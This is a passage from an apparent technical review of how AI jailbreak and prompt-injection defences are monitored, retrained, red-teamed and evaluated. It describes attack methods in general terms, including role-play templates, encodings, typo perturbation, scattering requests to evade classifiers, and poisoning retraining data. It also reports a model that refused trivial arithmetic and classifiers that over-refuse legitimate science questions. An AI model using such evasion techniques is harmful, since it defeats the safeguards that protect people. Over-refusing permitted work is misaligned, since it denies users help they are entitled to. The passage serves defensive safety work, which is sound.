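Since self-labelling cannot cope with a truly unfamiliar jailbreak, Piet and colleagues also built active monitoring, which tests what a prompt does and ignores how it is worded. A universal jailbreak should work with many harmful requests, so the system takes the original request out of a suspicious prompt and tries others in its place.

The system starts with conversations in which OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the model's reply as harmful, which leaves out most traffic and keeps the cost down. A language model then separates the prompt into a template and the request inside it. If a prompt tells the model to play a lawless character and then asks for malware, the instruction to play the character is the template and the malware is the request. The system puts ten other requests into the template, each for a different kind of harm,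 and sends the resulting prompts to Mistral. If the replies contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system classifies the template as a jailbreak.

The system counts kinds of harm instead of harmful replies because a model sometimes ignores the substituted request and answers the original one. A long prompt for one violent story might produce ten violent replies but be useless for anything else. The system would give it a score of one and treat it as a single-purpose prompt.

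On the main test set, active monitoring did worse than the regularly retrained detector. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies and 81.5% of all jailbreaks, while the retrained detector caught 99.8% of all jailbreaks. Active monitoring did better on attacks unlike anything in the training data. The researchers tested both systems on prompts from AutoDAN and GCG, two programs that automatically search for text, some of which looks like nonsense, that makes a model comply.

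| Share caught, among attacks that produced harmful replies | AutoDAN | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | 10% | 14% |
| Active monitoring | 51% | 79% |

Most of the prompts that active monitoring still missed were partly gibberish, so the language model could not separate them properly. The retrained detector's low scores are consistent with other tests on unfamiliar attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, blocked 72% of plain harmful prompts but only 12% of the same prompts written in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits.

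The retrained detector and active monitoring can work together. About 57% of the attacks that the detector missed had produced harmful replies, and active monitoring caught three quarters of those. When the researchers let active monitoring overrule the detector automatically, the true positive rate rose from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. For a service with a million requests a day, 100 of them attacks, that would catch one extra attack every ten days and raise about 1,000 extra false alarms every day. At those rates, it makes more sense to use active monitoring as Piet and colleagues mostly recommend, to find suspicious prompts for human analysts, who can add the confirmed attacks to the detector's training data. Its usefulness would also vary greatly over time, because it adds little until somebody invents a new technique.

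### What the 2023 data leave out

The test set covers human-written jailbreaks that fit in a single message and work with many requests. Attacks that are spread over several messages or built for one purpose may change at a different speed.

The daily frequencies are also estimates, and votes only imperfectly indicate how often a jailbreak is used. Shen and colleagues note that JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023. If so, much of the later change in the simulated attacks came from votes shifting among existing jailbreaks, which would be easier for a detector to keep up with than a steady supply of new ones.

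The most serious limitation is that no attacker was trying to evade the detector. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know it exists, and the jailbreaks in their data had evolved against OpenAI's models. Once a detector is in use, attackers adapt to it as spammers adapt to spam filters, and small edits may be enough to evade it. In November 2023, OpenAI released a version of GPT-3.5 that resisted most of the jailbreaks in JailbreakHub. Shen and colleagues tested jailbreaks from the main groups against it, and the best succeeded 47.7% of the time. After they introduced typing errors into 10% of the words, the best success rate was 85.7%. Self-labelling would help such attackers, because every jailbreak that evades the detector is used in the next round of training as an example of a harmless prompt.

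### Drift in live systems

Evidence from live systems has begun to appear in 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety classifier that the Chinese security company Sangfor runs for business customers. Between April and June 2026, 15 new kinds of threat required an update. Sangfor's staff had previously managed three or four a month, so they would have fallen behind. An automated system handled 14 of the 15, and staff took over the other, an attack in a language for which the system could not generate good training data.

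The system retrains as needed rather than on fixed dates. It measures how far each conversation lies from the ten most similar ones in the training data, sets aside conversations that are unusually far away, and groups them by similarity. When a group reaches 30 conversations, staff decide whether it is a new harm, a harmless change in what customers ask, or noise. The company considers automatic discovery unreliable for new jailbreak techniques, so its staff collect examples from customers, red teaming, research papers and forums. Once staff confirm a threat, an update takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. Under a monthly schedule, retraining would begin an average of 15 days after a threat appeared, assuming threats appear at random times.

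Human confirmation takes about two hours per threat, but Sangfor keeps it because it makes the training data harder for attackers to corrupt. The threshold of 30 conversations seems reasonable for gambling advice, which is one of the threats, but would be far too high for a threat such as help with a biological weapon.

A standard test can hide drift. On a test of misinformation about territorial sovereignty, Sangfor's original classifier had an F1 score of 0.22, and the updated one scored 0.99. On role-play prompts, the original was instead too strict, catching 97% of attacks but also flagging 67% of harmless prompts. Over the same six updates, the classifier's score on Aegis, a public safety benchmark, only rose from 0.86 to 0.88. A team that reran only Aegis would have missed both the weaknesses and the improvements. The tests of new threats consist largely of traffic that had exposed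 a weakness, so the low scores do not measure how far the classifier had declined overall.

Three of the six threats that Ming and colleagues examine in detail were new subjects to block, not new ways to disguise a request. Piet and colleagues assumed that the correct label for a prompt never changes, which is reasonable for a ten-month study of jailbreaks. But companies change their rules, and a detector that trains on its own labels cannot learn a new rule.

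Two studies of prompt injection give different impressions of how fast it changes. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two catalogues of internet-connected machines. They confirmed about 15,400 injections, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. Among the affected pages with archived copies, 65% had contained the injection a year earlier and 93% three months earlier. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied pages that a commercial browsing agent had visited. Among distinct injections, the share using role manipulation rose from 21.4% in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026.

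The two findings are compatible. In the web crawl that made up most of their data, Khodayari and colleagues traced about 80% of the injections to the sites' own operators, many of whom wanted to deter or identify AI crawlers. Operators with those aims have little reason to revise their text every month. The mix of injections a browsing agent encounters also depends on which sites its users visit, so it can change even if the pages stay the same.

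Ordinary requests drift as well. Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold that keeps the false positive rate within a limit. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on a tidy collection of harmless instructions, then applied them to messages from real chatbot users. One detector wrongly flagged 12% to 27% of those messages, depending on the model it was protecting. An operator therefore needs to set the threshold on a recent sample of harmless traffic, and set it again after each retraining.

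### How to read a trend

A company can use its own logs instead of guessing from votes, but the number of attacks its detector reports each month can still be badly misleading. The invented figures below describe a service that quadrupled its traffic between March and September and replaced its detector in between. Staff checked every alarm, so the second row contains only real attacks. They looked for successful attacks by running the same offline monitoring over the replies from both months.

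| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 million | 4 million |
| Attacks the detector caught | 1,000 | 3,600 |
| True positive rate of the detector in use | 50% | 90% |
| Estimated attacks | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Estimated attacks per million conversations | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Successful role-play attacks per million | 10 | 5 |
| Successful translation attacks per million | 10 | 25 |

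The detector caught 3.6 times as many attacks in September, but dividing by the true positive rate shows that the number of attacks only doubled. Dividing that number by traffic shows that attacks became half as common. Successful attacks still rose from 20 to 30 per million conversations. Role-play attacks became less of a problem, while attackers who translated their requests into another language got through more than twice as often. The team should therefore work on translation, a priority that only the last two rows show.

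Correcting for the detector is the hardest of these steps. To estimate the true positive rate, people have to label a sample of conversations that includes some the detector did not flag. The estimate will be too high if the detector misses a new technique and the sample contains no examples of it. If the company still has the March conversations, it can run the September detector on them and compare the two months using the same detector. Running the old detector alongside the new one for a few weeks also helps.

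Checking what a detector flags matters as much. Chen and colleagues started with about 1.1 million distinct pages, many flagged by the browsing agent's own classifier and the rest by simple text patterns. They had three language models judge each page twice and kept those with at least four votes out of six, which left only 5.3% of the pages. A provider that loosened a text pattern and reported the raw matches could easily create an apparent surge in attacks.

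A change in the protected model can also distort a trend. Shen and colleagues ran the same jailbreaks on three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023. The average attack success rate was 68.5% on the March version, 67.1% in June and 10.3% in November. The drop came from changes to the model, but a reviewer who saw only the falling number of successes might have concluded that attackers were losing interest. Running a fixed regression set against every new version distinguishes the two explanations. It can also expose a crude fix, such as the November version's refusal even to add 1 and 1 when the question came with one of the blocked jailbreaks.

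*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) also separated attempts from successes, in 2.2 million conversations from WildChat and five other collections. In WildChat, the toxicity of users' messages stayed about the same, while toxic replies fell in June 2023, probably because OpenAI updated its models. Creo and colleagues found that jailbreaks were no more complex than ordinary conversations and did not become more complex over time, and took this as evidence against an escalating arms race.

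That conclusion goes too far. The study counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt only if the user's message was itself toxic, so a politely worded jailbreak would count as normal. Its measures of complexity, such as variety of vocabulary, would also miss a new trick that replaced an old one of similar length and style, and such a change can make a detector outdated even if attacks are no more sophisticated.

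Counting uses measures the load on the defence, while counting users measures how far a technique has spread. In WildChat, 211 users accounted for 3,903 uses of one erotic jailbreak, about 18 each, while 531 users tried DAN about four times each. The injections that Khodayari and colleagues found differ even more in how widely they spread. One template appeared on 1,463 pages across two sites, and another on 1,019 pages across 1,018 sites. Blocking two sites would stop the first template but not the second.

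Judging a retrained detector also requires grouping attacks by technique. Tehabsim and colleagues found detectors with good overall scores that missed most attacks of a particular type, and showed that adding examples of one type could make a detector worse at catching others. They recommend reporting the true positive rate for each type separately, at a fixed, low false positive rate.

New techniques have no group yet, so they are easy to overlook. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical alarm for them. For every incoming attack, the system measures how unusual it would be as an example of each known technique. It expresses this as a p-value, *p*, which is roughly the share of that technique's known examples that are at least as unusual. For each technique, the system averages −log *p* over the last ten attacks. The technique with the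 lowest average fits those attacks best. If the lowest average is above a threshold three times in a row, the alarm goes off.

Suppose the only known techniques are role-play and translation. If recent attacks have a *p* of about 0.5 as role-play and 0.01 as translation, the averages are about 0.7 and 4.6. The lower average is small, so the attacks are probably ordinary role-play. If *p* is 0.01 for both, the lower average is 4.6, and neither technique explains the attacks. A switch from role-play to translation should not normally set off the alarm, though it can do so briefly while the last ten attacks include both.

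In tests, this method detected 45.8% of new attack sources. A version that accumulates evidence over the whole history detected 64.8%, but attacks from before a switch can keep affecting its results. Both assume that attacks arrive in runs of a single technique. On a busy service, attacks from many people arrive mixed together, so a team would probably have to apply the test separately to each account or group of similar prompts. Even then it would miss many new techniques, and staff would still need to read a regular sample of conversations.

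## Rapid response from late 2024: repairing a defence after a few examples

When analysts confirm a new jailbreak technique, they may have only a handful of examples of it, far fewer than a classifier normally needs for training. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) suggested that a developer could watch for new jailbreaks and use a few examples of each to quickly block its whole family, instead of seeking a defence that resists every jailbreak. At the time, people were publicly breaking even the best new defences within hours of release.

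### From one example to a thousand

The method starts by generating more examples, a step the researchers call proliferation. A language model summarises the strategy of one successful jailbreak and writes a new prompt that applies it to a different harmful request. If the original put a question about identity theft in a film script, a variant might put a question about hacking in another script. Peng and colleagues generated up to 1,000 variants of each technique and combined them with harmless prompts from WildChat, so that a defence could learn to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

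Many of the variants were poor copies. In one case, the model was supposed to write a coded request for help breaking into a network, but the message decoded to a muddled question about secure access. A classifier trained on such a prompt learns to treat a nearly harmless question as an attack, so it makes sense to check the variants before using them.

To test the idea, the researchers chose six jailbreak techniques, including encoded requests and conversations that escalate gradually. They protected three chat models with Llama Guard 2, which screened each prompt before the model answered. Each defence could learn from a few successful examples of every technique, and in some tests from only one. The researchers then tested it on harmless WildChat prompts, new attacks of the same kind, and altered versions it had not seen, such as messages in Morse code when it had learned from another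 simple code.

They compared five ways of using the variants.

| Defence | How it works | Familiar attacks | Altered attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Llama Guard trains on the variants | Success rate fell by 99.6% | Success rate fell by 93.6% |
| Text patterns | A language model writes search patterns that match the attacks | Success rate fell more than 15-fold | Much less effective than on familiar attacks |
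| Similarity score | A simple statistical model compares numerical summaries of prompts | Improved with more examples | Much less effective than on familiar attacks |
| Examples for the classifier | Llama Guard sees the five most similar known attacks before it decides | Improved with more examples | Held up better than text patterns |
| Added reminder | The system attaches a safety reminder to the user's message | Improved with more examples | Sometimes more effective than on familiar attacks |

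The percentages are averages across the three chat models after a repair using one example of each technique. They are relative reductions, so if half of all attacks had succeeded before the repair, about 0.2% of familiar attacks and 3.2% of altered ones would succeed afterwards. All five defences made the system refuse more harmless prompts, and the retrained classifier added the fewest refusals.

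Much of the classifier's success came from the variants. When it was trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, 12% of attacks succeeded, averaged over the familiar and altered ones. With 1,000 variants of each technique, about 1.3% did. Using a stronger language model to write the variants helped less than adding more of them. Without variants, the added reminder was more effective than the retrained classifier, but adding variants hardly improved it. A team could therefore use a reminder as a stopgap while it generates variants and trains a classifier.

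### How far the result carries over

The reported number of extra refusals is probably too low. Peng and colleagues set the classifier's threshold after training so that it would refuse as many harmless prompts as before. They also trained and tested it on prompts from WildChat, which they acknowledge may explain part of the result. In Anthropic's own test of the method, false positives rose on difficult biology questions, which shows that people whose legitimate work resembles the attacks can be wrongly refused more often.

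A remedy is to generate harmless prompts that closely resemble the harmful ones. Ming and colleagues describe a system at Sangfor that generates about 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts for every new threat. For a jailbreak technique, it applies the same disguise to innocent requests, so that the classifier doesn't learn to block the disguise itself. For a forbidden subject such as help with gambling, it generates legitimate questions about the subject, including how to discourage gambling. After the gambling update, the true positive rate rose from 42.6% to 98.9% and the false positive rate fell from 17.8% to 1.5%. Using ordinary chat prompts as the harmless examples would have made it harder for the classifier to learn to tell harmful gambling requests from legitimate ones, because it could have separated the two sets by topic alone.

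The altered attacks in *Rapid Response* also had a fixed design, whereas real attackers can study a repair and try to get around it. Peng and colleagues warned that someone who knew how the system worked might exploit it. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that attackers can submit jailbreaks crafted to corrupt the retrained classifier, so developers need to screen submissions before training on them.

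Even a perfect repair cannot undo the harmful answers a model has already given, so Peng and colleagues considered rapid response more suitable when a single answer does little damage. For example, an attacker who needs weeks of advice may lose access before finishing. The developer also has to find the jailbreak in time, which is easier if most people who discover jailbreaks are well-intentioned and use similar techniques to malicious attackers.

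### How Anthropic finds jailbreaks

Anthropic made rapid response part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which it described in May 2025. The safeguards are meant to stop people with basic scientific training from using its models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic expected such people to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which would leave time to find and repair a jailbreak. It acknowledged that the safeguards protect less well against threats that require only a little help from a model.

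The outside firms that watch forums and black markets for Anthropic also look for access keys stolen from customers who are exempt from the classifiers. An attacker with such a key could avoid the classifiers without a jailbreak.

Offline monitoring needs conversations to analyse, which is a problem when business customers don't want their data stored. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that Anthropic has introduced a system for these customers that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Without stored conversations, however, analysts would find it harder to search for earlier uses of a newly discovered technique.

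Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses, are another source. The 2025 programme paid more for jailbreaks that worked on more questions and produced better answers. Anthropic estimated that a skilled person who needed 50 hours to earn the maximum of $26,000 would make $520 an hour. The maximum has risen from $15,000 in a programme that Anthropic announced in summer 2024, to $25,000 in one that Anthropic (2025) ran in May on classifiers it had not yet released, to $35,000 in the current version of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*.

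The current programme accepts reports at any time and gives participants free access to a copy of the latest model with its live classifiers. Participants have to extract detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Anthropic also uses the programme to test its offline monitoring, by checking how many of the successful jailbreaks that participants report had been detected. The result may not apply fully to real attackers, who have more reason to hide what they are doing.

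Someone who finds a jailbreak may be able to sell it for more than a bounty pays. Anthropic's 2025 plan therefore included watching for black-market sales and raising its bounties if universal jailbreaks proved to be worth more.

Participants in the current programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. This reduces the risk of somebody copying an attack, but makes it harder for outsiders to judge how many weaknesses the company found and how well it repaired them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that outside researchers still lack effective ways to report jailbreaks, and that developers should tell policymakers and users when jailbreaks exist. Since May 2025, Anthropic has also accepted reports of universal jailbreaks that people find on public forums, and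 in 2026 it opened a separate programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5.

### The public challenge of February 2025

Most of these bounties test Constitutional Classifiers, the live checks at the centre of the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of rules about what the model may discuss, and has language models generate training examples from it. The rules might allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making a chemical weapon. According to Anthropic, the first generation of classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

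In an early test, Anthropic asked participants to get answers to ten forbidden questions from a model guarded by a prototype defence. It invited 405 people, and 183 actively took part. They spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

The company then opened a demonstration version to the public. Participants had to get eight questions about chemical weapons past the classifiers, and they could see from an automatic grader whether the model's answers were detailed enough. Anthropic reports that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question but only four completed all eight. Those four spent an estimated 50 hours each on average, and none took less than 33. After completing seven questions, they each needed at least three more hours for the last one.

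These figures don't show how much effort a universal jailbreak takes, because only one of the four winners used one, according to *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* by HackerOne, which helped run the challenge. Another winner used a "borderline-universal" jailbreak, and the other two combined several separate jailbreaks. The 50-hour average also leaves out everyone who gave up, so a typical participant might have needed much longer or might never have succeeded.

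The challenge was in some ways easier than a real attack. Participants received feedback from the grader, and those who got through the sixth question needed at least 40 rounds of it. Somebody trying to make a weapon would have to judge the answers without that help, and might waste time on wrong ones.

Most of Anthropic's caveats suggest that the deployed system could be weaker than the one in the challenge. The company planned to use smaller classifiers in production and to allow fewer false positives. Its earlier tests had also shown that some questions are easier to jailbreak than others, so an attacker might need answers that are easier to obtain than those in the challenge. Few people in early 2025 had much practice attacking models guarded by classifiers, and Anthropic expected attackers to improve.

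A jailbreak that gets past the classifiers may still be of limited use. In a small trial, Anthropic gave 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire a virus. A third of them had only the internet, a third also had an unguarded model, and the rest had a guarded model and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the others. There was no significant difference between the jailbreak group and the internet group, even though the jailbreak group got an extra day because of technical problems.

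With only eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against applying the result to other jailbreaks. In later tests reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), one jailbreak lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, while another lowered it only to 49%.

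### Quick repairs and redesigns

Anthropic's response to a jailbreak depends on whether the public knows about it, how good the model's resulting answers are, what a repair would require and how much the repair would disrupt legitimate users. Some jailbreaks need only a quick repair, while others need a new kind of defence. Work with government testers in 2025 provides examples of both.

The quickest repair in those accounts took one business day. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer and use websites for its user. They found two software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. They got past those protections about half the time by combining the flaws with a prompt injection. An attacker could have taken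 control of the systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on other websites.

OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report. This is weak evidence of how quickly a company can make a model resist prompt injection, because the attack also depended on conventional software flaws, and removing any necessary step stops it. The example does show why testers should examine the whole product. Testing only the model would not have found the flaws, and a team that looked only at the software might have dismissed them.

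Repairs to OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse took longer and involved many rounds of testing. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, the company met the UK AI Security Institute about once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed reports and responded with product changes, corrections to its enforcement of bans, and additional classifier training. Some weaknesses were in the product's configuration, which let harmful material through without any moderation check. Retraining a classifier would not have fixed these, because the material never reached the classifier.

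Unlike ordinary attackers, the testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, switch off some protections to examine others separately, and continue without being banned. By the end, they still found universal jailbreaks, but developing one required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned an outsider who tried the same thing.

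Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports a similar arrangement, with daily contact during critical periods. The company patched some of the weaknesses its government testers found, including one where false notes in a prompt could make a classifier let the prompt through. After the testers found a more sophisticated universal jailbreak, the company restructured its safeguards, because patching that one attack would have left the underlying weakness in place. Anthropic found that bounties bring in many varied reports, while expert teams are better at finding complex attacks like this one.

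Both companies were describing their own repairs. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and a statement from NIST (2025), which houses CAISI, confirm the collaboration, and NIST says it led to concrete improvements. Neither source gives independent measurements of how quickly the companies fixed the problems the testers found.

### Rebuilding the classifiers

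*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a redesign of this kind. The first generation used one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could scatter a harmful request through innocent text, or have the model answer in terms that seemed harmless to anyone who hadn't read the prompt. New training examples might have blocked particular versions of these attacks, but the answer classifier would still have lacked the prompt, which it needed to interpret the answer.

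The researchers therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. In tests with human attackers, they counted serious jailbreaks, meaning those that answered more than five of eight target questions in enough detail.

| System | Attack messages | Serious jailbreaks | Per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
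| One classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| One classifier for both, with a cheaper first check | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The rate fell by about half, but the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally robust, the second would do at least this well about one time in four by chance. The third system had the same rate as the second over more messages, which is further evidence of an improvement, though its testers worked with different questions and payments.

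Reading everything together increased the computing power needed for the checks by about 50%. The researchers reduced this with a smaller classifier that checks every conversation and passes about a tenth of them to the larger one. A false alarm from the small classifier only leads to another check, so it can flag conversations more readily without annoying users. The final version starts with an even lighter check that uses the model's internal activations. This version needs about a fortieth of the computing power of the single large classifier.

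The final version flagged 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 requests per million, while the first generation had refused 0.38%, or 3,800 per million. After more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody had found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's.

That result deserves some caution. Participants in the bounty programme also found no universal jailbreak for the version whose first check used less compute, but experts outside the programme found one with considerable effort and automated tools. When a bounty produces no universal jailbreak, the defence may be strong, or the people who could break it may not have taken part.

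### What an update must pass before release

Anthropic can train a new classifier in less than an hour, so deciding whether to release it can easily take longer than training it. That decision depends on the release gate, which should test the classifier on the new attacks, variants kept out of training, the regression set and harmless requests, because an update can do well on any three of these and badly on the fourth. The invented figures below show a classifier that should not be released.

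| Test | Required result | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported examples of the new attack blocked | At least 95% | 20% | 99% |
| Held-out variants of the new attack blocked | At least 90% | 22% | 94% |
| Whole regression set blocked | No lower than before | 97.0% | 97.2% |
| Role-play attacks in the regression set blocked | At most 2 points lower | 98% | 90% |
| Harmless requests flagged | At most 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.09% |

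The new classifier stops the new attack and slightly improves the overall result on old ones, but it is worse than before at recognising role-play. The team should add more role-play examples, retrain and run all the tests again. The team would have missed the problem without a separate result for each technique.

The held-out variants need to come from jailbreaks that the team set aside before generating its training data. If the team generates 1,000 variants of one jailbreak and then splits them at random into training and test sets, the classifier will be tested on near-copies of its training prompts, much like the malware detectors whose developers shuffled their apps. Variants written by different people or a different language model make a harder test.

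Anthropic used a regression set of this kind before releasing its ASL-3 classifiers. The set consisted of attacks from an earlier bounty programme that had extracted at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The new system blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for a previous system that had withstood thousands of hours of red teaming. Rerunning old attacks revealed a difference between the two systems even though both had a good record against human attackers.

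A higher score isn't always better, however, so a team has to decide which items it wants to block before it sets a required result. The same classifiers blocked only 64.6% of the items in one public test of hazardous knowledge and 72.3% in another. Anthropic considered this acceptable because the public tests deliberately leave out the most dangerous questions. The classifiers blocked 100% of the questions from Anthropic's own trial about planning an attack.

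Testing the limit on false positives requires a large sample. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false positives among *n* independent harmless requests is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With a limit of 0.05%, a team would need about 6,000 harmless requests without a single false positive to be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit. A test with only 500 requests would show no false positives more than half the time even if the true rate were twice the limit.

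Live traffic can provide enough requests. Cunningham and colleagues measured their 0.05% by shadow deployment, in which a new classifier scores real conversations but cannot block them. Staff can inspect the conversations it flags before it affects any user. Shadow deployment is less useful for measuring missed attacks, because the traffic may contain very few attacks and nobody knows in advance which conversations contain them.

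Sangfor's system applies its gate automatically. According to Ming and colleagues, an update goes live if its F1 score on the new threat is at least 95 out of 100 and its score on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than 5 points. If the new score is below 90, the system generates new training data. Otherwise, it gives the classifier extra training on its mistakes. Two of the six updates the paper examines in detail needed this extra training. After a second failure, staff take over. Each version starts from the same base model, so the company can discard a bad update without its effects carrying over to later versions.

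This gate is clear and quick to apply, but it could let some bad updates through. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms, so a good result on one can hide a poor result on the other. An experimental version of the gambling update scored 94.0, just short of the requirement, even though it wrongly flagged 8% of harmless test prompts. The 5-point allowance also applies to each update separately, so several small losses could add up to a large one. For the first threat Sangfor added, though, the score fell only from 96.7 after its own update to 96.2 five updates later.

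The gate also checks only threats that the system has already learned. After the second update, the score on a public set of attacks disguised in logical notation fell from 78.2 to 70.8. Sangfor had not yet added that technique, so its gate did not check for it and let the update through. A fixed outside test and a separate limit on false positives would make this kind of damage easier to notice. Rajesh Khanna Bolloju described a gate with such a limit in an October 2026 talk for SecWest, which organises security conferences. His team releases a new classifier only if it still catches enough attacks and keeps false positives within the limit. The team retrains on wrongly blocked requests as well as missed attacks.

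In an emergency, a company may decide to accept more false positives for a while, as Anthropic did with the classifier it trained after the Fable 5 bypass in June 2026. Agreeing on such an exception and a review date in advance is safer, because a temporary restriction can otherwise remain long after the danger has passed.

### Checking the defences after release

Anthropic planned to reassess its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year. It also listed changes that would require attention sooner, such as public universal jailbreaks, leaked access keys or too few active bounty hunters. If a change could seriously weaken the case that the safeguards were sufficient, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer would have to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. This limit is much longer than the one to ten days for adjusting a classifier, but it also covers problems that no classifier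 update can solve.

One such problem is a classifier that isn't running. Anthropic said in 2025 that if its output classifiers failed and the model answered harmful requests, it would treat this as somewhat worse than a universal jailbreak in circulation. It expected such failures to be rare, and planned to keep an inventory of its deployed models to check that each product had the necessary protections.

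*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic later discovered its biological weapons classifiers had been off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors, and that it downgraded an assessment it had made in February. Contractors are a smaller and more easily identified group than the general public, so the number of exchanges alone doesn't show how much danger this created. But retraining the classifiers could not have protected those conversations, and a release gate that tested only the classifiers would not have revealed that they were off. Developers also need to check regularly that the classifiers are working on every route to the model, by sending harmless test messages that should trigger them.

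## Repeated robustness tests since 2025 and how to compare their results

A release gate shows whether an update is good enough to go live, but not whether the model is harder to break than its predecessor or a competitor's model, because each company chooses its own attacks and passing scores. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or how they compare across models. Since 2025, government testers, researchers and companies have published repeated robustness tests that partly fill this gap, but they measure different things.

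The cheapest robustness tests rerun a fixed set of attacks and report the share that succeed. Keeping the set fixed lets a team compare one release with the next, but it covers only known attacks. In adaptive tests, attackers adjust their methods to the defence, so the result depends heavily on who they are and how long they have. Other tests record how much expert time or money it takes to find a working attack. This measure is useful even if testers eventually break every system, because a jailbreak that takes a week to find will deter many more people than one that takes ten minutes.

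### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best-known measurement of expert time is in the UK AI Security Institute's trend report of December 2025. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to break one system's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to break those of another system released six months later. The first system still had a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new jailbreak. Once found, the two attacks worked about equally well. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours.

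Part of this difference probably reflects how well the developers kept up with public jailbreaks. If a company had already blocked the known weakness, the experts would have had to look for another, even if the company's model was no more robust to other attacks. The institute links the progress to extra layers of defence and to greater efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly.

Two systems are too few to establish a rate of improvement, and biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects. The institute found jailbreaks for other kinds of harmful request much more easily, and some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. Its experts measured whether the models complied, not whether the answers were correct or whether a novice could have used them.

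More capable models were not reliably harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a standard capability test, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition run with the security company Gray Swan. It reports an R² of 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. A stronger model can even be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that a weaker monitoring model does not. The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into its defences.

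Figures from the security company F5 are consistent with this. In July 2026, F5 Labs (2026) gave the latest flagship models average capability scores between roughly 38% and 53%, and security scores ranging from 16 for Grok 4.3 to 93 for Claude Sonnet 5. The capability range is so narrow that any link with security would be hard to see, but the scores do show that models of similar capability can differ widely in how well they resist attacks. A customer who switches to a more capable model therefore still needs to test its defences.

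### Published defences against adaptive attacks

Researchers often test a new defence on old attacks, as developers of image classifiers once did. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adapting their attacks to each defence. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

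The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mainly used automated attackers. Each attacker proposes a prompt, a grader scores how close it came to succeeding, and the attacker uses the score to write a better one. The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. It checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to get high scores from the grader without beating the defence.

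One of the defences, Spotlighting, marks trusted text and tells the model to give it particular attention. On a standard collection of ready-made injections, the attack success rate was as low as 1%, but an adaptive search raised it above 95%. For Meta SecAlign, which trains the model on examples of injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of four detectors that screen text for attacks, including Google's commercial product Model Armor, let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. Many of the successful injections resembled ordinary office instructions, so a detector could not have blocked them without flagging much more harmless text.

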